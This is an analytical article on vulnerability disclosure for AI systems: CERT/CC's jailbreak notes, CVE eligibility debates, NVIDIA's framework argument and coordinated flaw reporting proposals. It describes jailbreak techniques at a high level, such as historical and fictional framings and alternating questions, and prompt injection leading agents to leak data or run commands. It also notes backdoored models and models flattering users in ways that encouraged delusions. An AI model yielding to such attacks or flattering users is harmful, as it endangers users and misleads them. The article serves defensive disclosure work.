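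Later that year, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) examined what would happen if such flaws received CVE IDs. Three of its four authors had also worked on the note. The paper started from CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which covers any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. This definition is broad enough to include learned behaviour.

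The first option considered was a single CVE ID for the algorithm, gradient descent. The CVE program's rules at the time seemed to call for this, because nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent. But several people at CERT/CC, including some who co-wrote the paper, thought the flaw belonged in CWE, the list of weakness types. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor could take responsibility for it. Attackers also cannot reach some of the models trained with it. And many organisations require prompt fixes for any flaw with a CVE ID, which they could not make here.

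The other option was to give IDs to particular trained models. Spring and colleagues used the example of a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid its wearer from two models that detect people in video. A warning about those models could include advice such as using infrared cameras, because a pattern that shows up as heat is harder to make than a printed shirt. CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by improving its machine-learning models, was already close to a precedent.

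Assigning CVE IDs to models also had drawbacks. At the time, attackers could defeat any model's defences if they knew what those defences were, so every model would have had at least one open CVE ID on release. Spring and colleagues did not think this would overwhelm the CVE system, because they expected at most several hundred new IDs a year, compared with about 20,000 for all software in 2019. They worried more that researchers would see an ID as a stigma and stop sharing their models.

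Rating severity was another problem. When they applied the CVSS rules to the classifier flaw, it scored the maximum of 10.0 because a car crash was a plausible worst case. They suspected that CVSS was at fault and suggested that a decision method like SSVC would be easier to adapt.

Spring and colleagues concluded that many of the major changes would probably benefit both AI researchers and security teams, though they did not recommend for or against CVE IDs. Publishing habits would be one of the harder things to change, because AI researchers usually published new attacks without first warning anyone who used the algorithm. Spring and colleagues noted that medical device makers had also begun with little experience of handling vulnerability reports, and had improved with help from regulators and an industry group for sharing security information.

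### A jailbreak of ChatGPT

CERT/CC had a clear owner to contact for its first note on a chatbot jailbreak, VU#733789. The note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), reports that Dave Kuszmar found he could get forbidden answers from OpenAI's chatbot by giving the conversation a historical setting. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the note 45 days later, on 30 January 2025.

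CERT/CC's staff also tried the jailbreak, and it worked several times in a row. ChatGPT removed the tester's message for breaking OpenAI's rules but then answered it. This suggests that a separate filter flagged the request but did not stop the answer. If so, part of the problem was in ordinary software, which OpenAI could have fixed without retraining the model.

CERT/CC's test shows that an outside team can reproduce a jailbreak, even though a chatbot's answers vary between attempts. But CERT/CC did not publish how many attempts it made or how many failed, so its result cannot serve as a baseline for judging a later fix.

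CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, which in security work means reducing the harm it can do without necessarily removing the cause. As support, CERT/CC quoted an OpenAI spokesperson, who thanked it for the disclosure and said the company was constantly making its models more robust, but did not mention any change in response to this report. The vendor section of the same note lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown", and CERT/CC says there that it has received no statement from the company. The spokesperson's comment probably reached CERT/CC by email or some other route, and nobody copied it into the vendor section.

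### Two jailbreaks that worked across services

Three months later CERT/CC published VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), which is a better example of what a coordinator can add. The first jailbreak, from Kuszmar, relies on a fictional scenario and worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second, from Jacob Liddle, alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions and worked on all of these except Meta AI.

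Each jailbreak worked on every service with almost exactly the same wording, which CERT/CC took as evidence of a weakness common to many AI systems. It judged the jailbreaks to be "of low severity on their own" but thought that the number of services affected increased the risk. This is reasonable, because a criminal banned by one company can use the same text on a competitor's service.

CERT/CC did not notify all the companies at once:

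| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Status in the note | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | Unknown | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Not affected by Kuszmar's jailbreak; unknown for Liddle's | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | Unknown | None |
| X, for Grok | 8 April | 17 | Unknown | None |
| Microsoft, for Copilot | No entry | – | No entry | No entry |

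DeepSeek's example output appeared to reveal the system's internal settings and its system prompt, the hidden instructions a maker gives a model. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. It therefore considered the issue "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

DeepSeek accepted that its model could be jailbroken, but CERT/CC's note lists DeepSeek's status for that jailbreak as "Not Affected". The main text of the same note names DeepSeek among the affected services. CERT/CC counted a service as affected if its safeguards failed, whereas DeepSeek seems to have taken the word to mean a leak or a fault in the system's design. CERT/CC published both positions without reconciling them.

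The note's account of the fix is also hard to match with the table. CERT/CC wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. But of the seven companies with an entry in the note, six gave no statement, and DeepSeek's statement does not mention a change to its service. Some companies may have replied informally, as OpenAI apparently did in January. Even so, customers of the eight services could not tell from the note whether the service they used had changed.

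### What the notes leave out

These three notes lack several things that an ordinary vulnerability note includes. The table compares the notes with the public record of the React flaw, CVE-2025-55182.

| | React flaw | VU#425163, classifiers | VU#733789, ChatGPT | VU#667211, eight services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Listed | No product named | "ChatGPT-4o", with no version number or date | None |
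| CVE ID | Yes | No | No | No |
| Severity score | 10.0 | Blank, displayed as 0 | None | None; "low" in the text |
| Fix | New versions | None known; general defences | "Mitigated", without details | Services "altered", without details |
| How a reader can check | Compare version numbers | Test their own model with public attack tools | No method given | No method given |

The oldest note, from 2020, is the most useful on the last point because CERT/CC was writing partly for organisations that trained their own classifiers, and could refer them to free software for attacking their own models. Users of a hosted chatbot could try a jailbreak themselves, but they would risk breaking the service's rules and could learn little from a few failed attempts.

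CERT/CC also publishes its notes as data files that security software can read, and these contain even less information. The file for the eight-service note lists only DeepSeek's product, with the status "known not affected". A company that relied on the file alone would conclude that the jailbreaks affected no products. The ChatGPT note's file, which CERT/CC last revised on 27 July 2026, lists no products. Neither file has a CVE ID, a score or any machine-readable information about a fix.

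Some of these gaps are unrelated to AI. CERT/CC warns in the files that the data mainly identifies vendors rather than products and supports only two statuses, affected and not affected. Companies with the status "Unknown" are therefore left out of the data.

The product list is also empty in CERT/CC's file for VU#383552, a January 2026 note about The Librarian, an AI assistant that manages email, calendars and documents. Four of the flaws have CVE IDs, and the company had fixed them. CERT/CC could improve its files without solving any difficult AI problem, but the missing version numbers are harder to supply for a hosted model.

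The Librarian note is also the clearest example of how CERT/CC now treats different kinds of flaws in an AI product. The four flaws with CVE IDs were in a tool that fetched web pages, and an attacker could use it to reach the company's internal systems. Two other flaws let a user extract the assistant's system prompt, and CERT/CC gave these only its own internal numbers. The company did not think they mattered for security, and told CERT/CC that "prompt content is not a secrecy boundary in our threat model".

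CERT/CC can assign its own numbers to problems that fall outside the CVE program, so it put the two disputed flaws on record without first having to persuade the vendor or anyone else that they were vulnerabilities. But many organisations track only CVE IDs, so their scanning software would not show these flaws.

CERT/CC's *CERT Recently Published Vulnerability Notes* lists another flaw in the software around a model, a command injection in the MS-Agent framework. These later notes don't concern jailbreaks of a model by itself, so the two notes from 2025 are still the best examples of how CERT/CC handles such jailbreaks.

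### What CERT/CC has learned

CERT/CC's guide discusses the 2020 note under the heading "Who Owns an Algorithm?". The staff had not known whom to contact. The researchers who first described gradient descent could write another paper, but that would not repair any product, and CERT/CC could not tell which products used the method. CERT/CC concluded that coordinators normally assume the vendor is best placed to fix a flaw, and that this assumption may not suit some problems in AI.

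This serious concession applies more to the classifier note than to the jailbreak notes. Each of the eight chatbots had an identifiable owner who could change the service. CERT/CC knew whom to contact but did not receive a full reply.

CERT/CC also has experience with products that are hard to fix. For some connected devices, such as cameras and household appliances, the only repair is to replace the hardware. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* began as a list of problems with such devices, after a study in 2014 and 2015. CERT/CC now considers many of these problems common to AI systems. Hosted AI is easier to fix than a camera in one respect, because its maker can usually update the service for most customers quickly.

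CERT/CC also finds that companies receiving their first vulnerability reports are often surprised by the process and repeat arguments that the software industry settled decades ago. It expects AI developers to underestimate attackers, as device makers did. The poor response to the 2025 notes fits this pattern, although Google and Microsoft had handled vulnerability reports for many years.

CERT/CC's parent, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, set up a separate AI security incident response team in 2023. Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill presented its early lessons at a security conference the following year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). Also in 2024, CERT/CC's staff wrote a white paper on disclosing AI flaws and planned to incorporate it into the guide, according to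 *CVD for AI/ML* (ahouseholder, 2024), an entry on the guide's public task list.

McIlvenny made the case for coordination more directly in July 2026, in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. She argued that people who find a problem in one model do not usually check whether other vendors' products share it. CERT/CC can do that checking, and it now also receives reports through FLARE-AI, a new reporting tool. She said it could then issue CVE IDs and notes so that every affected company and user knows about the flaw. This would go further than CERT/CC did in 2025, when neither jailbreak note had a CVE ID, but she did not say whether jailbreaks would get them in future.

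### Why researchers want a coordinator

People who find jailbreaks often have trouble reporting them to the companies directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that, of the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automatic reply.

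OpenAI and Anthropic require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements to take part in their official programs for reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether researchers who sign may tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic's program for jailbreaks that help with hacking is more open, and explicitly allows researchers to report them to other vendors.

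Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would take reports throughout the year, grade them by one standard, and tell all affected companies and the relevant governments at the same time. The usual delay before publication would apply. CERT/CC's work on VU#667211 was a modest version of this. It got a report to Google, Meta and X, three companies whose chatbots had no proper channel for jailbreak reports in 2026. The only formal reply came from a Chinese company, although the US government sponsors CERT/CC.

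Both authors have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers. Their description of how companies treat such reports is partly first-hand, so it is informative but one-sided. They also want a new organisation, so their argument supports CERT/CC's method more than CERT/CC itself.

AI companies could instead share jailbreaks among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to exchange such information. This may be faster than going through a coordinator, but the companies decide what to share, and customers may never hear about it. Governments encourage software suppliers in general to use outside help, and a joint guide, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*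 (July 2026), recommends intermediaries such as national response teams.

### Whether a note helps without a fix

An office manager who read VU#667211 on the day it came out would have had no update to install and no way to confirm that her company's chatbot had changed. CERT/CC once advised people to use a different browser because of a flaw in the most popular one, but switching chatbots would have helped little here because the note covered eight of the best-known ones. Criminals could also read the note, in which CERT/CC outlined how the jailbreaks worked without establishing which services still allowed them. The React team, by contrast, published its warning together with the fix.

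A public note may not put much pressure on companies. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) raises the possibility that when developers cannot fully patch a vulnerability, they and the organisations using the system will be more likely to leave the system online despite the known flaw. People could even get used to ignoring public notes if many of them stay open permanently.

CERT/CC's defenders can answer that security teams already restrict or filter access when a flaw has no patch. CSET's *Securing AI* recommends that disclosures about machine learning emphasise such measures over patches, because patches for these flaws often fix only part of the problem and can be expensive or make the model perform worse. A company that has built a customer service tool on someone else's model can add its own checks on the output, but only if it knows that the model's safeguards can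 fail.

This is a good argument for publishing notes, but CERT/CC did not act on it in 2025. Neither jailbreak note included advice for customers, though the 2020 note did, even without naming a product. CERT/CC could easily have added a few sentences advising customers to limit what a chatbot can access and not to rely on its built-in safeguards alone.

Much of the benefit may come before publication, when the companies receive the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe a developer who learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Google disagrees and has said such problems take long-term work across several disciplines. The two notes from 2025 don't show which view is right, because no company recorded what it had changed or whether the change worked.

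CERT/CC could find out by repeating its own test. If a jailbreak failed in 300 independent attempts, CERT/CC could say with 95% confidence that the true success rate for that wording was below about 1%. Kuszmar's jailbreak worked on eight services and Liddle's on seven, so trying each one 300 times on every service where it worked would take 4,500 conversations. A script could run them, though someone would have to check how the answers were judged. CERT/CC would also need the companies' permission, since their rules generally forbid probing for harmful answers. The note could then give the date, the number of attempts and the number of successes for each service. CERT/CC would have to repeat the test from time to time, since hosted models change.

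## The view that CVE identifiers belong to the software around the model

Neither of CERT/CC's jailbreak notes from 2025 had a CVE ID, and some AI companies think jailbreaks should not get one. They argue that a CVE ID belongs to the application or framework that uses a model, because that software has versions to name and fixes to install. NVIDIA has made this argument in the most detail, and OpenAI follows a similar rule when it assigns CVE IDs.

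### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's rules, in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as "one or more weaknesses in a Product" that an attacker can exploit, causing "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Roughly, these three properties mean that secrets stay secret, nobody alters data or systems without permission, and the system keeps running. The definition also describes a vulnerability as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy".

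Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a poison after a user rewords a forbidden question. Nobody has read private data, altered a system or knocked it offline, so the jailbreak probably fails the first half of the definition. It may still meet the second half if the maker's rule against explaining poisons counts as a "security policy". But that rule could instead be about content, like a forum's ban on swearing. The definition also leaves unclear whether a flaw has to meet both halves or only one.

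Prompt injection is easier to classify. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant forward someone's private emails, confidentiality has failed, whatever the cause.

Other rules can support either side. CNAs must not base a decision solely on the type of technology, such as AI or cloud services. If they cannot reach a clear decision, they should lean towards assigning an ID so that people can discuss the issue. But they should not normally treat the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" technique for detecting or limiting attacks as a vulnerability. Malware that gets past a virus scanner is one example, and a jailbreak that gets past a safeguard classifier looks similar. The rules make an exception for techniques that are "fundamentally ineffective", which a researcher could invoke if one jailbreak worked on nearly every forbidden request.

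### NVIDIA's argument

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* describes a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but omits the second half of the definition, which covers behaviours and security policy. It argues that a model is a file of numbers which other software loads, and that the real vulnerabilities are in that software. NVIDIA publishes models itself, so it has an interest in keeping CVE IDs from being assigned to them.

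It sorts most proposals for model CVEs into three categories:

- flaws in the application or framework that runs the model, such as insecure handling of user sessions, which can get a CVE ID for that software
- supply chain problems, such as tampered weights or poisoned training data, which organisations should track by checking where their files and data come from
- statistical behaviour common to all models, such as memorising training data, bias and sensitivity to hostile inputs, which developers have to allow for when they design an application

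NVIDIA compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends queries to a database through an application and works out secret data one bit at a time. The database answers each query correctly. The application is at fault because it passed the attacker's text to the database unchecked, so any CVE ID belongs to the application. According to NVIDIA, a model under attack is also working as designed, and the application has failed to control access or detect hostile queries.

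The comparison is weaker for prompt injection. A programmer can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending a visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as an instruction. Language models offer no such separation, so application developers have no equally reliable defence. It is also debatable whether a jailbroken model is working as designed, since its maker trained it to refuse the request it answered.

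NVIDIA suggests that anyone considering a CVE ID for a model ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an ID would help its users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. For example, an attacker with unrestricted query access to any model can train a copy on its answers. Because this is true of models in general, an ID for one model would add no information specific to it.

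NVIDIA applies this reasoning to five types of attack:

| Attack | Where NVIDIA places the fault |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by collecting its answers | An application that allows unrestricted queries or reveals too much detail |
| Extracting private training data | A system without enough privacy protection or monitoring |
| Hostile inputs, including jailbreaks | An application that does not detect or limit them |
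| Malicious code that runs when a model file loads | The framework or the file format |
| Poisoned training data | Usually the supply chain, but sometimes the model |

Poisoned training data is the one exception. An attacker who plants a backdoor during training produces a particular set of weights that misbehaves reproducibly, and people can name, test and replace that file. NVIDIA accepts that a deliberately backdoored model may deserve a CVE ID, though it thinks supply chain checks will often work better.

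The CVE program's rules allow for this exception. CNAs may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, but they must not do so for general-purpose malicious code. A tampered copy of a well-known model could therefore qualify, while a model built to be malicious from the start might not.

### The working group's playbook

The CVE program has tried to write its own guidance on AI since 2024. An informal group had begun discussing the subject by August of that year, according to the program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). The group considered a bug in an AI tool straightforward, but it was less sure whether poor answers could count as a vulnerability, or what to do if a company used a model trained on medical conditions for ordinary business. It also wondered how to name the versions of a service that its maker updates daily or more often.

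According to the CVE Program's meeting notes, a board member argued in December that limits were urgent because outside organisations might otherwise decide what CVE IDs cover in AI. The group had grown to 30 members and had designed a survey on which AI problems were "CVE-able". When it reported back on 22 January 2025, the results were "surprisingly mixed". The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) give no figures but show that the group was still trying to agree on the difference between terms such as "model" and "system".

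According to the CVE Program's minutes for May 2025, a draft of the guidance was circulating and the group planned tags to identify AI-related CVE records. Such tags could help someone find records like the Copilot one that Microsoft filed under ordinary command injection.

The group presented the board with a draft playbook for organisations that release products containing AI on 1 October 2025. The draft concentrated on prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. According to the CVE Program's minutes, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and the need to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

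The program does not appear to have published the playbook since. Its most visible work on AI in 2026 has concerned a different problem, the growing number of software flaws that people find with AI tools. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on this in July, and more than 700 people registered. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* also deals with AI companies as finders of flaws in other organisations' products. The rules that took effect in August mention AI only as one of the technologies that cannot be the sole basis for a decision, so CNAs still have to judge whether a flaw in a model's behaviour qualifies.

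The working group's observation about applications is probably correct for existing records. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE records published between 2021 and 2025. About 1.57% of them (roughly 2,000) were relevant to AI, and about two thirds of those concerned traditional flaws. But these figures can't show whether model flaws should get IDs, because if CNAs believe that jailbreaks don't qualify, few will appear in the records, however many people find.

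### What the AI companies do

OpenAI is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for its own products. Its policy, published on 20 November 2025, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI calls these "AI model safety vulnerabilities" and asks people to report them separately. It assigns CVE IDs mainly to important, exploitable flaws in software that it distributes, including flaws that users must fix themselves. It will "generally not" reserve a CVE ID for a problem on its own servers.

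ChatGPT runs mostly on those servers, so many flaws in it would get no CVE ID even if they were ordinary bugs. This is hard to reconcile with the rule against deciding solely on whether a product runs in the cloud. OpenAI could answer that it considers whether users need to act, and that "generally" allows exceptions.

In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVE records for flaws in its cloud services that customers do not have to fix, and by December Google had announced a similar policy, according to the CVE Program. As a result, a flaw in Microsoft's hosted Copilot may have a public record when a similar flaw in ChatGPT does not.

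Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* quotes an older version of the CNA rules, which defined a vulnerability as a weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" that is usually fixed by changing the code. This wording fits model weights poorly because programmers don't write them. Microsoft has still given CVE IDs to flaws that involve planted instructions, such as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In those cases, it could identify a product and data that an attacker might steal.

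*Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reports that Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) on 28 July 2026. Its scope covers software, services and open source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. Because services are included, Anthropic could assign a CVE ID to a flaw on its own servers. Anthropic's bug bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and gives a separate email address for reporting them. These terms only determine which reports the bounty program handles, so they don't show how Anthropic would respond to a request for a CVE ID.

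| Company | CVE IDs for flaws on its own servers | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally no | Outside its CVE policy |
| Microsoft | Yes, for some that need no action by customers | Not mentioned in its definition |
| Google | Yes, for some that need no action by customers | Outside Google DeepMind's vulnerability program |
| Anthropic | Possible, since its scope includes services | Outside its bug bounty |

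Even if a company refuses, a Root can still decide that a public flaw is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a dispute in which a vendor did not at first regard a reported issue as a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the researcher's case and eventually published the record itself. Someone with a well-documented public jailbreak could try the same approach, and a Root's decision would give other CNAs an example to follow.

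### Two flaws in the software around a model

The view works as intended for CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and review code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and problems). The record on CIRCL's website lists affected versions from 16.0 onwards, with fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. It also classifies the weakness under a CWE code specific to prompt injection.

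An administrator who runs her own copy of GitLab can compare its version with this list and install an update without knowing which model GitLab uses or how often that model follows hidden instructions. But the record lists only GitLab as affected, so it doesn't warn developers of other applications that use the same model.

Similar records exist for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* lists several, including CVE-2026-21852, a data theft flaw for which users should update to version 2.0.65.

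The process went less smoothly for MS-Agent, ModelScope's framework for building AI agents. The CERT Coordination Center's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) describes CVE-2026-2256, a flaw in the tool that agents use to run commands on a computer. The tool checked each command against a list of forbidden patterns, but an attacker could get around it. If an agent read an attacker's document, hidden instructions in the document could lead the agent to run the attacker's commands.

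The model's tendency to follow instructions in whatever it reads was part of the cause. But the code also had an obvious defect, and NVIDIA's rule correctly assigns the CVE ID to the framework. A better check in the framework's code would protect users whichever model they connected.

CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and received no statement. It published its note 46 days after the notification, with no patch available. It advised users to give MS-Agent only trusted or validated content, isolate it from other systems and restrict its permissions. It also recommended replacing the list of forbidden commands with a list of permitted ones.

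This case partly supports the view, because the CVE ID was useful even though the vendor had fixed nothing. But it also weakens NVIDIA's claim that a CVE ID for a model would give users nothing to act on, because most of CERT/CC's advice would also make sense for a model that often obeys hidden instructions. A company could keep untrusted documents away from such a model and limit its permissions without waiting for anyone to retrain it.

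### Cases that are harder to place

CVE-2019-20634 is a flaw that let outsiders copy Proofpoint's email filter by using its scores. It seems at first to be a clear counterexample to this view, because the attackers were targeting what the filter had learned.

NVIDIA could still place the fault in the application, since Proofpoint's product revealed more information than it needed to. The CVE record also names the product, not the model inside it. It handles the version problem by listing the product as affected up to a date, 8 September 2019. The current rules explicitly allow dates, so a CNA could do the same for a chatbot that changes every week.

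However, an attacker who found a deceptive email without using the scores could still get it through. Under the current rule on imperfect detection, a CNA might refuse an ID for that email alone but assign one for the leaked scores. This distinction is workable, but the record then covers the part of the problem that was easier to fix.

Apple's Face ID flaw fits this view less well, because it has a CVE ID even though the fix was to improve the models themselves. Few people would object to that record, since the models came inside a phone with numbered software updates, and unlocking the phone was plainly a matter of security. The case suggests that whether a flaw affects a security function in an identifiable product matters more than whether its cause lies in code or in weights.

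This view is even harder to apply to openly released weights. Thousands of developers may download the same model and build different applications around it, so there is no single application to assign the CVE ID to. Under NVIDIA's rule, each developer would be responsible for protecting their own application, which is reasonable for weaknesses that all models share but less reasonable for a defect in one release.

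Suppose the maker of a popular downloadable model publishes version 2, and a training mistake makes it follow hidden instructions far more often than version 1 did. Developers could avoid the problem by returning to version 1. The flaw would pass NVIDIA's second question, because it is specific to one model and an ID would help people find and fix it. It could also pass the first if it exposed private data. One record for the model would be much more efficient than thousands of separate ones, as when a single CVE ID covered the React flaw in every framework that included the same packages.

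NVIDIA's only exception is for deliberate poisoning, but an accidental defect of this kind would leave users in almost the same position. Either way, they would need to replace a particular file, and the cause would matter little to them.

The case for assigning a CVE ID is weaker for jailbreaks of downloadable models. Anyone who has the weights can usually train the model further until it stops refusing, so a criminal has little need for a jailbreak prompt. Defenders would learn almost nothing new from a record of one that worked.

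### Jailbreaks without a public record

The main drawback of this view is that a jailbreak can end up with no public record. NVIDIA places the fault in the application that failed to detect the hostile input. By that logic, a jailbreak of ChatGPT could receive a CVE ID as a flaw in the ChatGPT application, which OpenAI owns. But OpenAI's CVE policy excludes jailbreaks because they concern the model's behaviour. If both positions prevail, a jailbreak gets no CVE ID, because the model is ineligible and the application's owner will not assign one.

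Customers may then never learn about a jailbreak that affects them, and a jailbreak without a CVE ID cannot enter CISA's list of exploited flaws. *No CVE No Problem*, an article by the security vendor Zafran, argues that when researchers describe the same AI problem in different ways, security teams find it harder to write detection rules, develop protections and set deadlines for fixing it. Its example is data poisoning, but jailbreaks are at least as easy to describe inconsistently, since a small change of wording can make one look new.

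Supporters of the view reply that a record nobody can act on is noise. The CVE Program's pilot instructions tell AI companies not to assign an ID if an attack needs an unsupported setup or has no meaningful real-world security relevance. In July 2026, participants in the program's forum reported that their workload had risen sharply and that separating useful findings from the rest took more effort. A jailbreak record with no version, no fix and no clear boundary would add to that workload. It might also be out of date before analysts read it if someone can produce a new variant every day.

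This reply has some force, but the CVE program already accepts records that require no action, and Microsoft and Google publish them for cloud flaws that customers cannot fix. At the July forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the program exists to solve a naming problem, and that a growing catalogue is no reason to panic. A name lets a company ask its supplier about a particular jailbreak, even if only the supplier can act on it.

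When Microsoft publishes a cloud flaw that needs no action from customers, it can normally say that it has fixed the problem, and customers can check whether anyone exploited it earlier. A jailbreak record, by contrast, might stay open for years while the attack's success rate rose and fell with each change to the model. This is a good reason to keep thousands of individual prompts out of the CVE list, but a much weaker reason to exclude a jailbreak that works reliably on a named service on a known date. NVIDIA does not propose another public register for such jailbreaks.

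## The view that AI flaws need a reporting system of their own

People who want a separate reporting system for AI argue that a system designed around the three guarantees in the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability (confidentiality, integrity and availability) will keep leaving out many of the harms models cause. For example, a model used to rank job applications might place women below men with the same qualifications. Some women would lose interviews as a result, but the flaw would breach none of the three guarantees.

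### Harm without an attacker

Some of these harms occur without anyone acting in bad faith. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, recalls that OpenAI had to update its models in 2025 after finding that their excessive flattery of users sometimes seemed to encourage delusions. A security team investigating such a complaint would find no intruder, and any single answer might look harmless. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Knight that companies apply different standards to problems like these, so some go unrecognised.

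A jailbreak does involve someone trying to get round a safeguard, but it often breaches none of the three guarantees either.

Supporters of a separate system sometimes understate what the CVE program already covers. Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE records for machine-learning flaws in 2024, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeats that figure, but Apple's Face ID flaw brings the total to at least three. Even so, more such records would not help the women in the hiring example.

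### Judging a model against its stated purpose

Cattell and colleagues call their alternative Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. A model's maker would publish an extended model card that states the model's intent (what it is for and who should use it) and scope (what it can and cannot do, including its known limitations). A flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope.

In the hiring example, the maker might state in the card that the model ranks English-language applications for office jobs and treats men and women alike. Ranking women lower would then count as a flaw, but handling Spanish applications badly would not, because the maker never claimed the model could process them.

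This lets makers avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues partly deal with that problem by letting the scope expand to common uses the maker did not foresee. If many employers were using the model on Spanish applications, reports about that use could become valid.

Cattell and colleagues also want an independent panel to settle disputes, because either side can mislead the public. A maker can reject a valid report by claiming that the error is within its system's normal rate, and an outsider rarely has the data to check. A reporter can collect a few damning mistakes from a system that works well overall. Their example is Facebook's moderation models, which enforce a long rulebook for billions of people. An outsider who sees one wrong decision cannot easily tell whether it reveals a flaw or is an understandable mistake.

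A Root in the CVE program can already overrule a vendor on whether a public flaw is a vulnerability, but it must apply the program's definition. The panel would instead compare the model's behaviour with what its maker had promised. Cattell and colleagues also propose automated checks to reproduce reported problems, and a public list called Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE.

Organisers tested much of this at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received detailed model cards, wrote reports that had to be statistically valid, and could take disputes to an independent panel. Hundreds of people took part, so the procedure can work at that scale. A permanent panel would have a harder job because it would receive reports all year about chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use.

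### Protecting the people who report flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by 34 authors, identifies three obstacles for outside researchers: the AI field has no culture of reporting flaws, there are few channels for reporting them, and people who test models without the maker's invitation have no legal protection. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise the group's proposed remedies as standard flaw reports, protection for researchers and shared infrastructure for coordination.

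Researchers need protection because they normally find jailbreaks by asking a model for things its maker forbids. This usually breaks the terms of use, so reporting a jailbreak means admitting to breaking them. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do such work in good faith. Companies can make this promise themselves, but each promise binds only the company that makes it.

*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten US state bills on the most capable AI models and found that they regulate developers, not researchers. None of the bills has a safe harbour for security research that uses AI tools, including the use of one model to test another.

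The coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who needs it, so the person who finds a flaw would not need to know who uses the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how tags could be used to route the reports. Meta might subscribe to reports tagged with the name of its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity.

Tags would be especially useful for downloadable models, whose makers often don't know who has built on them. Developers who build on a model could subscribe to its tag to receive reports about it. The centre would still have to check subscribers, since the reports would also be useful to criminals.

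### Twelve places to send a report

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is the most developed attempt to build what the 2025 group asked for. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems, including forms from AI companies, security bodies and public databases. One of the 12, from the OECD, is a proposed framework that has no public form yet. The table shows eight of them alongside FLARE-AI.

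| System | Accepts reports about | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
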